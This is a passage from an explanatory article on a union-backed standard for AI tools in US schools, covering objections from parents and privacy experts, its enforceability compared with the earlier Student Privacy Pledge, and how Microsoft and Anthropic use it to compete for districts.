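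If OpenAI signed the standard, much of students' ChatGPT use would also remain uncovered. The standard applies only to products that an educational institution has agreed to use, and most teenagers who use ChatGPT do so through consumer accounts or without an account.

### Objections from parents and privacy experts

Kelly Clancy, a New York parent who campaigned for the city's moratorium, called the standard "a giant nothingburger". She objects that it doesn't properly address AI's effects on learning and well-being. Microsoft's Justin Spelhaug replied more generally that AI should never undermine either. He sees the standard as a chance to "raise the bar" and address some of the sceptics' concerns.

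Clancy is largely right about learning, because none of the ten principles requires a company to show that students learn more with its product. The independent study has to compare how products perform for different groups of students, so it could find no difference between groups even if a tutor worked badly for all of them. Her criticism on well-being is less fair, because the standard bans companion features and requires procedures for messages about suicide, self-harm and violence.

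Josh Golin, who runs the online safety nonprofit Fairplay, thinks the protections are meaningful but worries that schools will mistake good privacy terms for a reason to use AI. He also thinks the standard will be effective only if all AI companies sign it, according to Gecker. Under the standard, each district must request the terms, choose its settings and pursue any breach. When a company handles data on a district's behalf, the district must also get any parental consent the law requires for children under 13.

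The unions don't claim that the standard settles whether children should use AI. In May, the AFT called for a ban on student-facing AI in elementary schools, which the standard doesn't include. Michael Mulgrew, president of the AFT's New York City branch, supports both the standard and the city's moratorium. He wants trained teachers to examine AI tools before the city considers lifting it.

Amelia Vance, the student privacy expert who criticised Anthropic's FERPA claims in July, said the standard is far from the industry's first such effort. A software trade association and the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, launched the best-known earlier one, the Student Privacy Pledge, in 2014. Companies that signed promised not to sell student data or use it for targeted advertising. Microsoft was one of the first to sign, and Google joined in 2015.

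Districts couldn't enforce the pledge through their contracts. The FTC could treat a broken promise as deceptive, but somebody had to persuade it to act. In December 2015 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, complained to the FTC that Google had broken the pledge by collecting data on students' browsing, which Google denied. In 2022 the Future of Privacy Forum removed Illuminate Education, a software company, from the pledge after a large breach of student data, but removal couldn't compensate the districts or get the data back.

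Weingarten answers such comparisons by saying that the AFT's terms are legally enforceable and that anything less is "simply a wish list". The terms are a real improvement for a district that puts them in its contract. For other districts, the standard works much like the old pledge. The AFT takes the role of the Future of Privacy Forum, but it can also go to court.

### Safety terms as a way to win schools

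Microsoft and Anthropic are now using safety terms to compete, at least in their marketing. The agreement calls the standard a "seal of excellence", which a company can advertise and the AFT can remove. Anthropic's Elizabeth Kelly said the company can work with teachers only if schools "trust us". The terms could also help sales, since just over half of the districts in CoSN's survey require safety information from suppliers.

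On 2 December, Microsoft published guidance for parents that explains in plain language how schools use its AI tools and what controls teachers have. Principle 7 required guides like this within 90 days of signing, and Microsoft met the deadline four days early. Principals can also send the guidance to worried parents, some of whom are suing Google.

There is little evidence so far that the standard attracts new customers. Spelhaug said about two dozen districts had expressed interest in adding it to their existing Microsoft contracts. That is about 0.2% of the roughly 13,000 US districts, though a few large ones could account for many students, and the terms had been available for only a month. No district appears to have said publicly that it switched to Microsoft or chose Claude because of the standard.

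Any advantage may also be brief, because Google and OpenAI can sign the same document. Google has less need to, since most schools already use its software and its own terms include similar limits on training and advertising. OpenAI has more to gain, because it needs districts to approve a product that many of them once blocked.

The standard could make it easier for schools to change assistants, since companies have to let schools export their data for free and can't create barriers to leaving. But it doesn't cover the email, files and office software that make leaving Google or Microsoft expensive. Microsoft can therefore agree not to lock schools into its AI tools and still tie free student licences to paid ones for teachers.
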